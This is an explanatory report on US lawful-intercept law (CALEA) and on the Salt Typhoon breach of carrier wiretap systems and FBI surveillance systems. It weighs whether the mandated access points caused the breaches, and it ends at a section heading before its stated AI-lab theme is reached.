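# Salt Typhoon's breach of US wiretap systems and what it implies for government access to frontier AI labs

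## How court-ordered wiretaps are built into phone networks

Lawful interception is the practice by which a phone or internet company copies one customer's communications and passes the copy to a government agency under a court order or other legal authority. Most countries require their phone companies to be able to do this. In the United States, the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) of 1994 requires it of carriers, a term that covers companies that provide phone connections and, since a 2005 ruling, those that provide internet connections. A carrier's lawful intercept system is the equipment and software it uses to run its taps. It is one example of a mandated access point, a technical capability that a law or official order requires a company to build or keep so that the authorities can obtain data or have an action carried out.

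In 2024 it emerged that a Chinese state hacking group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into several US carriers and reached the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps. The breach revived an argument from the 1990s that intruders will eventually use any access point built for the government. The argument now bears on artificial intelligence because governments and outside evaluators are gaining several kinds of access to frontier AI labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models) and to the chips those models run on. How well the wiretap case applies to AI depends on how a tap works, who controls it, and what it exposes.

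### Why Congress passed the law

For most of the telephone's history, a wiretap took little engineering. A pair of copper wires joined each customer to the local exchange, and police with a court order fixed alligator clips to the terminals and listened. *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995), a paper written for Congress by its technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, describes how that arrangement ended. Until 1984, AT&T set the standards for nearly the whole national network, so a method that worked in one city worked in the next. The company's breakup ended this uniformity, while computers were replacing the electrical switches that had routed calls. Nearly half of the major phone companies' switches were digital in 1989, and 80 percent were in 1993.

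A wiretap clipped to a customer's phone line misses forwarded calls. When the customer turns on call forwarding, the exchange sends incoming calls to another number, so the conversations never travel down that line. Mobile phones have no individual line to tap this way.

The law was unclear too. In 1968 Congress made private wiretapping a crime and authorized police to wiretap under a court order, but didn't specify what a phone company had to do to help. In 1970 a federal appeals court sided with a company that had refused to help the FBI, and two months later Congress amended the law to require technical assistance. But the House Judiciary Committee noted in *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994) that no court had ever decided whether a company also had to design its network so that wiretaps remained possible.

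The committee's evidence that new technology was defeating wiretaps came largely from the FBI, which gave it 183 instances of federal, state and local agencies running into technical problems. The largest group, 54 cases, involved cellular systems with too few ports for all the taps agencies wanted. In 33 cases the agency could not capture both the sound and the digits a target dialed at the same time, and ten cases involved call forwarding. The survey was informal, and the FBI supplied the details in confidence, so outsiders could not check them. But the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, confirmed that several technologies caused problems for wiretaps, though it had also found in 1992 that the FBI had not adequately defined what it needed. The phone companies' chief spokesman also agreed that police would probably lose much of their ability to tap some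 of the newer services.

### What the law requires and what it leaves to the carrier

Section 103 of CALEA has listed four required capabilities since Congress passed the law. A carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them without intercepting anyone else's. It must be able to do the same with call-identifying information, meaning the signals that show where a communication comes from and where it goes. It must be able to deliver both in a form that the agency can transmit to a site away from the carrier's premises. And it must do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of people not covered by the order and keeping the government's interceptions secret, including the fact that they exist.

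Agencies often want only the call-identifying information, which they can get with a separate kind of order. The law still uses the names of the devices that once collected this information. A pen register records the numbers a target contacts, and a trap-and-trace device records the numbers that contact the target, but neither captures what anyone says.

Carriers have a good deal of freedom in how they meet these requirements. CALEA does not let law enforcement agencies demand a particular design or forbid a new service. Industry bodies write the technical standards, and a carrier that follows them counts as compliant, so two carriers can both obey the law with quite different intercept systems. This freedom was a deliberate retreat from the original versions of the legislation, which, according to the House Judiciary Committee, would have kept services off the market if police could not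 tap them. The statute contains very little about how well carriers must defend their intercept systems against hackers.

CALEA similarly does not require a carrier to decrypt a customer's communications unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. The committee added that carriers could still offer encryption for which they kept no key. CALEA therefore does not cover end-to-end encryption, which only the people communicating can undo, and the long dispute over built-in access to encrypted products has largely taken place outside CALEA.

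Congress authorized $500 million to adapt equipment already in service at the start of 1995. If the government did not pay to adapt older equipment, that equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. The requirements of section 103 took effect in October 1998, four years after enactment, and carriers could ask for up to two more years.

### The extension to broadband and internet calling

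The 1994 law exempted "information services," and the House committee named internet service providers among the companies it meant to exempt. Ten years later, many calls and most data traveled over those companies' networks. In March 2004, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, to apply the law to internet providers.

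In *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005), the FCC extended the wiretap law to broadband and internet calling through a clause it had never used before. The clause lets the commission treat a company as a carrier if its service replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and if the public interest favors doing so. The FCC reasoned that people in 1994 used phone lines both to talk and to dial up the internet, and that internet calling replaces the first use and broadband the second. It therefore covered broadband providers that run their own facilities, along with "interconnected" internet calling, which can generally exchange calls with the ordinary phone network. It also read the word "switching" to include routers, the machines that direct internet traffic.

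Universities and libraries challenged the order in court, but the D.C. Circuit (2006), the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to regulators, upheld it 2–1. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *D.C. Circuit Affirms FCC CALEA Broadband Order* (2006) that the result surprised some observers because one of the judges had been openly hostile to the FCC at the hearing. That judge, Harry Edwards, wrote in dissent that the commission "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute." CBS News, in *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*, also quoted Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, who objected that the ruling stretched a law written for "the telephone system of 1994" to cover "the Internet of 2006." The committee's plain words supported Leahy and Edwards. The FCC could answer that the same committee had meant the law to cover the transmission of an email, though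 not its storage, and that in 1994 most people reached the internet through phone lines that the law did cover.

In practice, the FCC won. Its second order, *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006), held the newly covered companies to a deadline of May 14, 2007, and gave them 90 days to meet the security rules. From then on, much of the country's internet equipment had to be ready for wiretaps, as well as its telephone exchanges.

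### One wiretap from the order to the agency

Suppose the FBI wants to listen to a suspected drug trafficker's calls. Investigators must first get approval from a senior Justice Department official. A federal prosecutor then applies to a judge, showing probable cause and explaining why ordinary investigative methods would fail or be too dangerous. The judge issues two orders, according to the Office of Technology Assessment: one authorizing the agency to intercept the calls, and one directing the carrier to set up the tap and listing the phone numbers. The authority normally lasts 30 days, and the judge can extend it.

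The carrier's security staff check the order, then enter the target's number, the dates and where to send the copies into an administration system. The system passes the instruction to the switches or routers that handle the target's traffic. In 1995 the FBI wanted carriers to be able to start a tap within 24 hours of a lawful request, and within a few hours in an emergency.

To tap a voice call, a switch typically adds a silent extra leg, much as it would for a conference call, and sends that leg toward the agency. Internet traffic has no single call to join, so the target's packets (the small blocks into which networks divide data) have to be copied instead. Some routers can copy one subscriber's packets themselves. In other networks, the carrier copies all the traffic passing some point to a separate probe, which keeps the target's packets and discards the rest. Because the probe receives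 everyone's traffic at that point, an intruder who could change its filter might collect far more than any court had allowed.

The copies go next to a mediation device, which converts data from different makers' switches into the standard format and sends each agency the material its order covers. Several agencies may be tapping the same person, and the FBI asked for systems that would keep each from learning about the others. The carrier sends the material over a leased line or an encrypted connection to the agency's monitoring site, where agents record it. The agents must try to avoid intercepting conversations unrelated to the case.

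Carriers in most of the world use a model from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute that divides the boundary between carrier and agency into three "handover interfaces." HI1 carries administrative instructions to start, change or end a tap, on paper or electronically. HI2 carries data about each communication, such as the numbers involved, the time and the duration. HI3 carries the content. American standards use other labels but also separate call data from call content. An intruder with access to HI1 could see whom the government is watching, and one with access to HI2 could see whom those people talk to, but only access to HI3 would let an intruder hear what was said.

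The FCC's guide for carriers lists three ways to comply: a carrier can develop its own system, buy one from an equipment maker or other vendor, or buy the service from a "trusted third party," an outside firm that enters the carrier's network, runs the intercepts and sends the results to the law enforcement agency. The carrier stays legally responsible, and the outside firm does not have to register with anyone to offer the service. This arrangement makes sense for a small internet provider that receives few orders. But a firm that serves many carriers has access to all of their networks, so a break-in there could expose the wiretaps of every client.

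### Who may switch on a tap

Section 105 of CALEA is the law's main protection against misuse. It allows an intercept inside a carrier's switching premises to start only with a court order or other lawful authorization, and only with "the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier." The House committee explained that agencies were not to activate taps remotely, and that agents were not to enter a switching office and connect a tap without the carrier's knowledge and consent. The rule does not cover the wires between the switching office and the customer, where government personnel may still connect taps themselves.

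A companion provision, the U.S. Congress's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act compliance*, requires the FCC to write rules on how carriers supervise the employees who activate taps. Carriers must also file a security plan with the FCC describing how they comply with CALEA. The FCC keeps these plans confidential and since June 2023 has accepted them only through an electronic filing system. The mandate has thus created a second collection of sensitive information, held outside the carriers, that an intruder might want to read.

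Section 105 puts a person at the carrier between the government and the switch, which is a real check on an overreaching agency but a weaker defense against hackers. The switch accepts commands from any account with the right permissions, so an intruder can use an employee's stolen login to send them. The Office of Technology Assessment thought in 1995 that carriers' own staff and contractors might be a greater threat than outside hackers. It listed precautions, including logging every entry to the intercept controls, banning dial-in access to them from outside, and encrypting the material on its way to the agency.

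### What a list of targets is worth

The same paper warned that hackers could find out who was under surveillance, and that even the number of taps on a single switch was sensitive. The warning mainly concerned criminals, but a foreign intelligence service has more to gain, because carriers also conduct surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which the FBI uses to monitor suspected spies.

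An intelligence service that obtained a carrier's list of wiretap targets could check it for the phone numbers of its own officers and informants, without needing names or case files. A match would reveal that the FBI suspected that person, and perhaps roughly when the suspicion began. The service could then call the officer home, warn the informant, or keep using the phone to feed the FBI false information. It could do all this without listening to any calls. A number's absence from the list would be weaker evidence that the FBI did not suspect its user, because the list covers only one carrier's customers and the FBI can watch people without tapping their phones. The list is also short and easy to copy, and copying it does not interrupt the taps, so the FBI might keep trusting a tap that the service has already identified.

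### Three questions about any access point

Anyone judging a mandated access point, in a phone network or an AI lab, needs to know who can operate it, what an intruder would gain from it, and whether the legal mandate created the weakness or only made an existing one more valuable to exploit. Under CALEA, the carrier's own staff are supposed to operate the system on a court order, but in practice outside firms also operate it, and so can anyone who steals the right credentials. An intruder could get anything from a list of numbers to live conversations, depending on which part of the system they reach. Whether the mandate created the weakness is harder to settle, and depends on what would have happened without the law. If hackers come in through a faulty router that the carrier would have owned anyway, CALEA has only put something valuable behind it, and the remedy is better network security.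 If they come in through the intercept software, or use it to collect what the network could not otherwise have given them, the mandate itself made the network less safe, and the remedy has to include changing or removing the access point. In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment called it uncertain whether complying with CALEA would make the phone network more vulnerable, and found no empirical evidence at that time that it would.

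## Salt Typhoon in the US carriers, 2024

On August 27, 2024, the Washington Post reported that Chinese hackers had broken into at least two large US internet providers. A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported further break-ins and gave the group's name, Salt Typhoon, which comes from Microsoft's naming scheme for hackers. On October 5, the Journal's *U.S. Wiretap Systems Targeted in China-Linked Hack* (Krouse, Volz and colleagues, 2024) reported that the hackers had targeted the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. AT&T and Verizon were among the victims.

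A senior FBI official told reporters in December 2024 that federal investigators had been working on the case since late spring and early summer, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). In late October the FBI confirmed an investigation jointly with CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. Neither agency described what the hackers had taken until November 13, when CISA (2024) and the FBI announced that they had found "a broad and significant cyber espionage campaign" at multiple telecommunications companies.

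In early December officials knew of eight US victims. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, raised the count to nine at a White House (2024) briefing on December 27. The government had given carriers a "hunting guide" to the hackers' techniques, which led to the discovery of the ninth company. Nine is a minimum, because a carrier that kept poor logs could have followed the guide and found nothing. By the time of the briefing, the hackers had reached about 80 providers, including foreign companies.

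### The evidence against China

On January 17, 2025, the Treasury Department sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, a Chinese company that it accused of direct involvement in Salt Typhoon. That August, agencies from 12 other countries joined the NSA, CISA and FBI in issuing *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory that named two more companies, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie. The agencies wrote that all three companies supply China's intelligence services, including units of the People's Liberation Army and the Ministry of State Security.

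The agencies stated these links without explaining how they had established them. The number of signatories makes the claims somewhat more credible, though several of the governments may have relied on the same intelligence. The Chinese government denies responsibility, as Tucker reported for the Associated Press, and its embassy in Washington accused the United States of trying to "smear and slander" China.

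*Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a congressional investigation had found three Chinese state-owned phone companies still had equipment, data center space or network connections in the United States, and that one company's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. The routing evidence is suggestive at most, since internet traffic crosses many networks whose owners know nothing about it.

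Some details in the August 2025 advisory may not apply to AT&T or Verizon. It describes related break-ins around the world since at least 2021. The agencies avoided the name Salt Typhoon and wrote that this activity "partially overlaps" with it, because security companies draw the boundaries between hacking groups differently.

### How the hackers got in

The entry routes that officials have described in detail went through ordinary network equipment. Carriers use large routers to move traffic between cities and between companies, and their staff manage these routers remotely. If a router's management page is accessible from the internet and the carrier has not updated the router's software, an outsider can attack it directly.

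NSA, CISA and FBI found that the hackers were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws. Two flaws in Cisco's router software worked together. One let an outsider create an administrator account without logging in, and the other let that account take full control of the device. Both had been public since 2023, and another Cisco flaw on the agencies' list dated from 2018. The agencies had seen no zero-day attacks, which use flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about. Hackers could get into some routers without a software flaw, because those routers accepted "cisco" as both the username and the password.

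The hackers worked from one router toward the rest of the network. Carriers often check administrators' logins through a central server, so login details cross the network whenever an employee signs in to a router. In one case the agencies describe, the hackers switched on the router's built-in recording function, set it to capture only login traffic, and copied the file out. Encryption protects that traffic, but in at least one break-in the router's settings file held the key in a form that anyone could reverse. With an administrator's password, the hackers could sign in to other routers as if they worked for the carrier. They also added their own addresses to the routers' lists of permitted connections, opened extra ports for remote login, and deleted logs.

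Neuberger said that at one carrier the hackers took over an administrator account with access to more than 100,000 routers. According to press reports, a high-level management account lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to the password.

The government's advice to carriers was correspondingly basic. CISA (2024) published it on December 3 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies told carriers to keep logs, list every device on the network and change default passwords, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). They also told engineers to manage routers over a network isolated from the one that carries customers' traffic. The FBI's diagnosis had not changed by February 2026, when Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official,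 said that "the most basic vulnerabilities" still give hackers their way in and that the FBI had not seen zero-day attacks in Salt Typhoon, according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026).

In December 2024 Jeff Greene of CISA said the agency could not be certain that the hackers had been evicted, because it still did not know the full extent of their activity. Neuberger said the hackers had erased logs and many carriers had not kept adequate ones, so investigators would probably never learn some of the details. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, later complained of "conflicting information" from the intelligence agencies and said he believed the hackers were still inside, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government*. Machtinger said in 2026 that the threat was "still very, very much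 ongoing" and that the group's intrusions had affected more than 80 countries.

### What they took

The theft of call records is the best established loss, since the FBI and CISA confirmed it in their November statement. The records show the dates, times and recipients of calls and texts, but not their content. Press reports put the number of users affected at more than a million, but no agency has confirmed that figure, and Neuberger said in December that the government did not "have a good sense" of the total. She said the hackers had located a large number of phones around Washington and in Virginia, and that officials believed they wanted to identify the phones' owners and determine which were government targets worth closer attention.

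The FBI and CISA also confirmed that the hackers had compromised the private communications of "a limited number of individuals," most of them in government or politics. Neuberger said the hackers had probably collected the calls and texts of fewer than 100 people, while earlier press reports had given a figure of about 150. The two figures may count different things, such as the people the hackers targeted and the people whose messages they obtained. The joint statement named nobody, but the press reported that the targets included Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's campaign staff.

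Some accounts of this loss confuse what the hackers could do with what they did. Neuberger said that they could locate millions of people and "record phone calls at will." The Washington Examiner described a hack that let China monitor virtually every phone call. Neither statement means that China recorded millions of calls, and Neuberger herself estimated that far fewer people were affected.

The third loss in the November statement relates most closely to the wiretap systems, but its wording is ambiguous. The agencies confirmed that the hackers had copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" under court orders. Read literally, this means information that the police had asked for, such as a suspect's call records. It could also cover the requests themselves, which would show whom the police were investigating. The agencies have not published a clarification,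 but officials gave some detail at a background briefing in December. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that the hackers had penetrated the portals at some carriers where law enforcement agencies submit court orders to monitor particular phone numbers. Intelligence officials use the same portals for some foreign surveillance, so the hackers would have gained "some idea" of which Chinese operatives were under scrutiny.

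News reports also said the hackers obtained an almost complete list of the phone numbers under wiretap. This would be the most damaging loss for American counterintelligence, because China could check the list for its own agents. It is also the least certain of the four losses. The November statement does not mention a list, and the officials who briefed reporters in December confirmed that the hackers had entered the portals but not how much they had copied. A portal might hold only the orders that one carrier received, or only the recent ones.

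The FBI official at the December briefing would not say which foreign intelligence surveillance systems the hackers had reached, but noted that the wiretap systems handle orders under the part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that covers foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. Those are the orders a Chinese intelligence officer would most want to see. An intruder in these systems would not automatically see surveillance under the act's Section 702, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant.

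China can keep using the data it stole. Machtinger said the hackers are probably holding it "in perpetuity," according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026). He also said the FBI did not know exactly what China intended to do with much of it. Call records can help identify a source years later.

### Whether the wiretap system was the way in

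The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, blamed the wiretap law, CALEA. EPIC (2025) wrote that the hack "was successful by exploiting a system" that the law had required carriers to build. If the hackers came in through the intercept system, CALEA created the vulnerability they used. But EPIC's statement offered no technical evidence that they did, and the officials who had seen the forensic evidence described a different sequence of events.

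A senior FBI official told reporters in December 2024 that the hackers did get into the wiretap environment, but that it was "not necessarily the initial entry vector" in all cases. At two of the victims, forensic analysis showed that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before they moved to the CALEA system and the devices around it. The Record reported that officials at the same stage of the investigation also objected to press reports that the hackers had focused on the wiretap system, calling it "one of several targets."

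EPIC's version could still be true for some victims. The official described only two and hedged with "not necessarily." A portal through which outside agencies submit court orders has to accept connections from outside the carrier, so it is a plausible way in, but no official has reported that the hackers used one. In August 2025, NSA, CISA and FBI still called the hackers' first points of entry a "critical information gap."

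Even so, the evidence favors the view that the hackers got in through ordinary network equipment. In the documented cases, they moved from the general network to the wiretap system. The August 2025 advisory lists flaws in widely used routers and firewalls, and the FBI's Machtinger blamed basic weaknesses. The FBI has a reason to prefer this account, since it depends on the wiretap systems and has defended the law behind them for thirty years. But the findings published by CISA and the NSA fit the same account, and carriers could check the details against their own equipment.

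The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the Department of Homeland Security had set up to investigate major hacks, was supposed to provide a fuller answer. It was examining Salt Typhoon and preparing a report on how to prevent similar breaches. On January 20, 2025, the first day of the new Trump administration, the department's acting secretary abolished all of its advisory boards, including this one, and the inquiry ended without a report. An independent panel with access to the carriers could have established how many of the nine resembled the two the FBI described.

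### What the hackers could have taken without it

The hackers could still have stolen the call records if the carriers had no intercept systems. Carriers keep those records for billing and for running their networks, and a hacker with administrator access can reach them without using an intercept system.

It is harder to tell how the hackers collected the political targets' calls and texts. An intercept system is built to pick out one person's communications, so it would have been convenient. But Neuberger attributed the recorded calls to the hackers' "broad and full access" to the networks and did not mention the intercept systems. The hackers could also have used the routers. Many routers have a function called port mirroring, which sends a copy of passing traffic to a second destination so that engineers can diagnose faults. The NSA, CISA and FBI found hackers using it, along with the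 routers' recording functions, to collect traffic from particular customers' networks. Calls on a modern phone network also travel as packets, so an intruder who controls the right routers can copy them.

An intruder who copies a carrier's traffic still has to pick out one person's calls, which CALEA requires carriers to be able to do. If the hackers used the intercept systems to start their own taps, the mandate contributed to this loss, but no official has publicly reported that they did. The number of victims does not show which method the hackers used, because they could have followed fewer than 100 people either way.

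The information about court orders depends much more on the wiretap systems, and the list of targets most of all. If the United States had no wiretapping at all, there would have been no targets to list, but CALEA did not create the list. Carriers would still have received court orders without CALEA, because their duty to assist the police dates from 1970, and by 2024 they would surely have tracked those orders on computers. CALEA did require every carrier to stay permanently ready to tap, and the carriers met that requirement with dedicated systems and portals that could be reached from the rest of the network.

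So CALEA at most made it easier for the hackers to collect the bulk of what they are known to have taken. The exception is the information about whom the government was watching. It existed because the government taps phones, and it was exposed because carriers kept it where someone with a stolen administrator account could reach it. Neuberger's main technical recommendation was to segment the networks so that an intruder in one part cannot move freely into the others. Done well, segmentation would have protected the wiretap systems without removing them.

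### What the critics blamed

Critics of the wiretap law saw the breach as confirming a warning they had made since the 1990s. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued on October 9, 2024, that nobody can build a backdoor that admits only the good guys. Security expert Bruce Schneier had made the same point the day before in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor* (2024), writing that the security community had objected to such access for years because the technology cannot distinguish legitimate users from anyone else.

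This objection correctly describes how an intercept system works, but it applies equally to the account that controlled 100,000 routers, which no wiretap law required a carrier to create. It is a reason to have as few powerful accounts as possible and to guard them closely. It supports abolishing the intercept system only if the system's particular dangers outweigh its usefulness to the police, and the breach is evidence only about the dangers.

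Schneier also guessed, from the wording of the first news reports, that the hackers had attacked one of the outside firms that handle wiretap orders for carriers. The guess was reasonable at the time, given how much access such a firm has, but the public evidence doesn't support it. Officials have since described break-ins at the carriers themselves.

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat and longtime critic of government surveillance, blamed the FCC. He said a breach was "inevitable" once the agency had let phone companies write their own cybersecurity rules. On December 10, 2024, he released a draft bill that would have left the intercept systems in place but ordered the FCC to set security requirements for carriers and make them test their systems every year. His explanation fits the known routes of entry better than blaming backdoors does, because a carrier with the same neglected routers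 but no intercept system would still have lost its call records and probably some of its calls.

The FBI, for its part, advised Americans to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which an intruder in the carrier's network cannot read.

### The FCC's security duty and its reversal

The Biden administration agreed with Wyden that voluntary measures had failed. At the December briefing Neuberger called them "inadequate" against China, Russia and Iran and urged the FCC's commissioners to vote for minimum requirements by January 15. Writing a new rule normally takes many months, and President Biden was leaving office on January 20. The FCC moved faster by interpreting an existing law.

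In January 2025 the FCC issued a declaratory ruling that section 105 of CALEA, which governs who may activate a wiretap, requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. This reading is appealing because a hacker who activates a tap intercepts communications without a court order or the involvement of a carrier employee, which section 105 forbids.

It is unclear how far the duty extends. Congress wrote section 105 mainly to stop government agencies from activating wiretaps on their own, and it gave no instructions about routers or passwords. EPIC, which supported the ruling, said in March 2025 that carriers had to secure the interception system against malicious actors. In August, EPIC (2025) described a broader obligation to protect sensitive phone information from attackers. The broader duty would have done more good, since the hackers entered through equipment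 outside the interception system, but it is further from the statute's text. A carrier could accept that it must secure its wiretap controls but deny that a 1994 wiretap law governs how it runs every router.

Several industry groups asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling in February 2025. EPIC opposed them, arguing that Congress had not passed CALEA to give carriers an excuse for negligent security. On July 30, staff from EPIC, Public Knowledge (a consumer advocacy group) and the R Street Institute (which generally favors limited regulation) went to the FCC to defend the ruling. But the FCC reversed it in November 2025, under the Trump administration.

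The law still requires carriers to be able to tap any customer, but the FCC no longer interprets it as requiring them to secure the networks that contain the taps. The older rules on supervising employees and filing security plans remain, but they were in force throughout the Salt Typhoon campaign and did not prevent it.

Congress has since moved toward voluntary standards. In September 2026, Warner and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill to create a working group of carriers, suppliers, experts and government agencies (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). The group would have 18 months to write best practices and would review them every two years or after a major incident. Carriers could choose to have an independent assessor certify them. Cruz argued that rigid federal mandates "quickly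 become outdated." But the weaknesses in this case were old, and a 2018 rule requiring carriers to install security updates and change default passwords would not have been outdated in 2024. Starks also reported that some officials worry public apathy has weakened the momentum for stronger rules.

### The warning of 2022

Two years before the breach became public, the government received a warning about the phone networks in a report commissioned by CISA, *U.S. Telecommunications Security 2022*. CISA withheld the report for four years. EPIC obtained it through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit and released it, with redactions, on November 19, 2026.

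Gallagher (2026) reported for Bloomberg News, in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, that the report described the situation as "perilous" and found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US networks. The report mainly covered Signaling System 7 (SS7), the set of messages phone companies around the world use to connect calls, deliver texts and find each other's customers. SS7 dates from a time when a few phone companies trusted one another, and a network will often answer a request without checking who sent it. Someone with access to SS7 can find out where a phone is and sometimes redirect its calls or texts. The report also covered Diameter, a newer protocol that does similar work.

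Two former officials told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon had not used SS7, the weakness CISA had kept quiet about, to gain access to the US networks. One of them, who was familiar with the breaches, said the hackers had used it for some early reconnaissance. Both spoke anonymously, but their account agrees with what the FBI and CISA had already published about routers and stolen credentials.

Wyden, whose staff had heard the report's findings in 2023, nonetheless argued that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to require cybersecurity standards and "prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks." That claim goes too far, because standards written in response to the report might have focused on SS7 and left the routers as they were, and the hackers had been active since at least 2021. When Neuberger asked British officials whether their country's mandatory rules would have stopped the attack,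 they said only that they would have found the hackers sooner, contained them faster, and kept the damage from spreading as widely.

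## Break-ins at the FBI's own surveillance systems, 2026

Carriers send the communications they copy for a wiretap to the agency that requested it, and hackers can attack that agency's computers too. On February 17, 2026, the FBI noticed abnormal log entries from an unclassified system that held results of the bureau's phone surveillance and personal details of people under investigation. Press reports identified the system as part of the Digital Collection System Network (DCSNet), which the FBI uses to receive what carriers collect.

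### The FBI's end of a wiretap

Most of what the public knows about DCSNet comes from nearly a thousand pages that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. *Inside DCSNet, the FBI's Nationwide Eavesdropping Network* (Singel, 2007) used them to describe three collection programs. DCS-3000, also called Red Hook, handled pen registers and trap-and-traces, which collect phone numbers but not conversations. DCS-6000, also called Digital Storm, captured the content of calls and texts. DCS-5000, a classified program, handled wiretaps on suspected spies and terrorists. By 2005 the network had 57 FBI monitoring sites, up from 20 at the start.

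Under a pen register order, the carrier switched on collection and its mediation equipment sent the dialed numbers to the FBI's software, probably over an encrypted internet connection. The monitoring sites shared a private network that Sprint ran for the government. The numbers went automatically to FBI analysts. Every night the bureau moved them on external storage devices to a separate database, where software searched for links between callers. One order could therefore leave copies of the numbers in several places.

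Anthony DiClemente, who ran the FBI's intercept section, told Singel that the carriers had "complete control" over starting a tap, and the privacy counsel of Cox Communications, a cable company, agreed. If that is still true, a hacker at the FBI's end can read whatever the carriers have sent but cannot start a new tap without deceiving someone at a carrier, perhaps with a forged court order. The rule that a carrier employee must activate each tap therefore protects better against a break-in at the FBI than against one at the carrier, where an intruder can steal that employee's login.

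DiClemente also said he knew of no breach of DCSNet and considered its security more than adequate. But an internal audit in 2003 had found that the DCS-3000 machines kept inadequate logs, lacked antivirus software and allowed unlimited password guesses. Staff shared logins, and every account had administrator privileges, so anyone who got into a machine could take full control of it. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, called the flaws appalling and thought the FBI was underestimating the danger from its own employees. The audit was 23 years old by the time of the breach, so it is poor evidence of the system's condition in 2026. The FBI had probably improved at least the logging, since it discovered the breach from log entries.

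### From unusual log entries to a "major incident"

The FBI first told Congress about the breach on March 4. AP (2026) obtained the notice, which described the system's contents as "returns from legal process," including pen register and trap-and-trace returns, and personally identifiable information about subjects of FBI investigations. A return is what a company sends back in answer to an order. At that point the FBI and the Justice Department had not determined how far the intrusion went. The White House called the FBI, NSA and CISA to a meeting about the breach in early March.

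On March 23, senior Justice Department officials classified the breach as a "major incident" under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which governs the security of federal agencies' computer systems. The term covers breaches likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security or other US interests, and breaches that expose a significant amount of personal information, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). Agencies must tell Congress within seven days of classifying a breach this way. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior official in the FBI's cyber division, said she knew of no other breach of the bureau's own systems classified as a major incident since at least 2020, according to Politico's *FBI declares suspected Chinese hack of US surveillance system a ‘major cyber incident’* (2026).

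Politico took the classification to mean that the hackers had probably compromised "swathes of sensitive data." That may be right, but the legal test is about likely harm, and nobody has said publicly which finding met it. Two people familiar with the second notice to Congress gave a narrower account in Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers*, saying the FBI had so far established that the breach exposed phone numbers. The personal details were in the same system, but no public account confirms that the hackers took them.

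The FBI has confirmed little. Its spokesperson said that the bureau had found anomalous activity on an unclassified network, that the intruders had gained access through a third party, and that the breach was a major incident. The FBI did not name the system. HSToday's *FBI Labels China-Linked Hack of Surveillance System a “Major Cyber Incident”* cited reports that it was DCS-3000, which fits the description of the contents, but IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* noted that neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had confirmed this. Unnamed sources told Fox News (2026) that the hackers had reached FBI systems in the Virgin Islands, not at headquarters. The location may matter little, because DCSNet was built so that an agent in one city could handle a tap in another.

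The most important gap in this account is the identity of the third party. The March notice said the hackers got past the FBI's security controls by using the infrastructure of a commercial internet service provider's vendor, or possibly of a provider that was itself a vendor. News organizations punctuated the phrase differently, so it is unclear which kind of company was involved. The company might have supplied the FBI with ordinary internet service, in which case the hackers could have used it to attack any office. Or it might have helped carriers deliver surveillance results, in which case the hackers would have come in through the route that CALEA requires carriers to provide. No public evidence favors the second possibility, but the FBI has not ruled it out.

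Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, blamed the intrusion on the Trump administration, which he said had driven out cyber experts. Damon Small, a director of the security firm Xcape, made a similar argument in Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System*. The article also reported that FBI Director Kash Patel had fired almost two dozen employees, many of them working on cyber and counterintelligence cases. Those firings came only days before February 28, so they can hardly explain an intrusion the FBI had noticed on February 17. Earlier departures might have weakened the FBI's defenses, but nobody has shown a connection.

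### The suspicion of China

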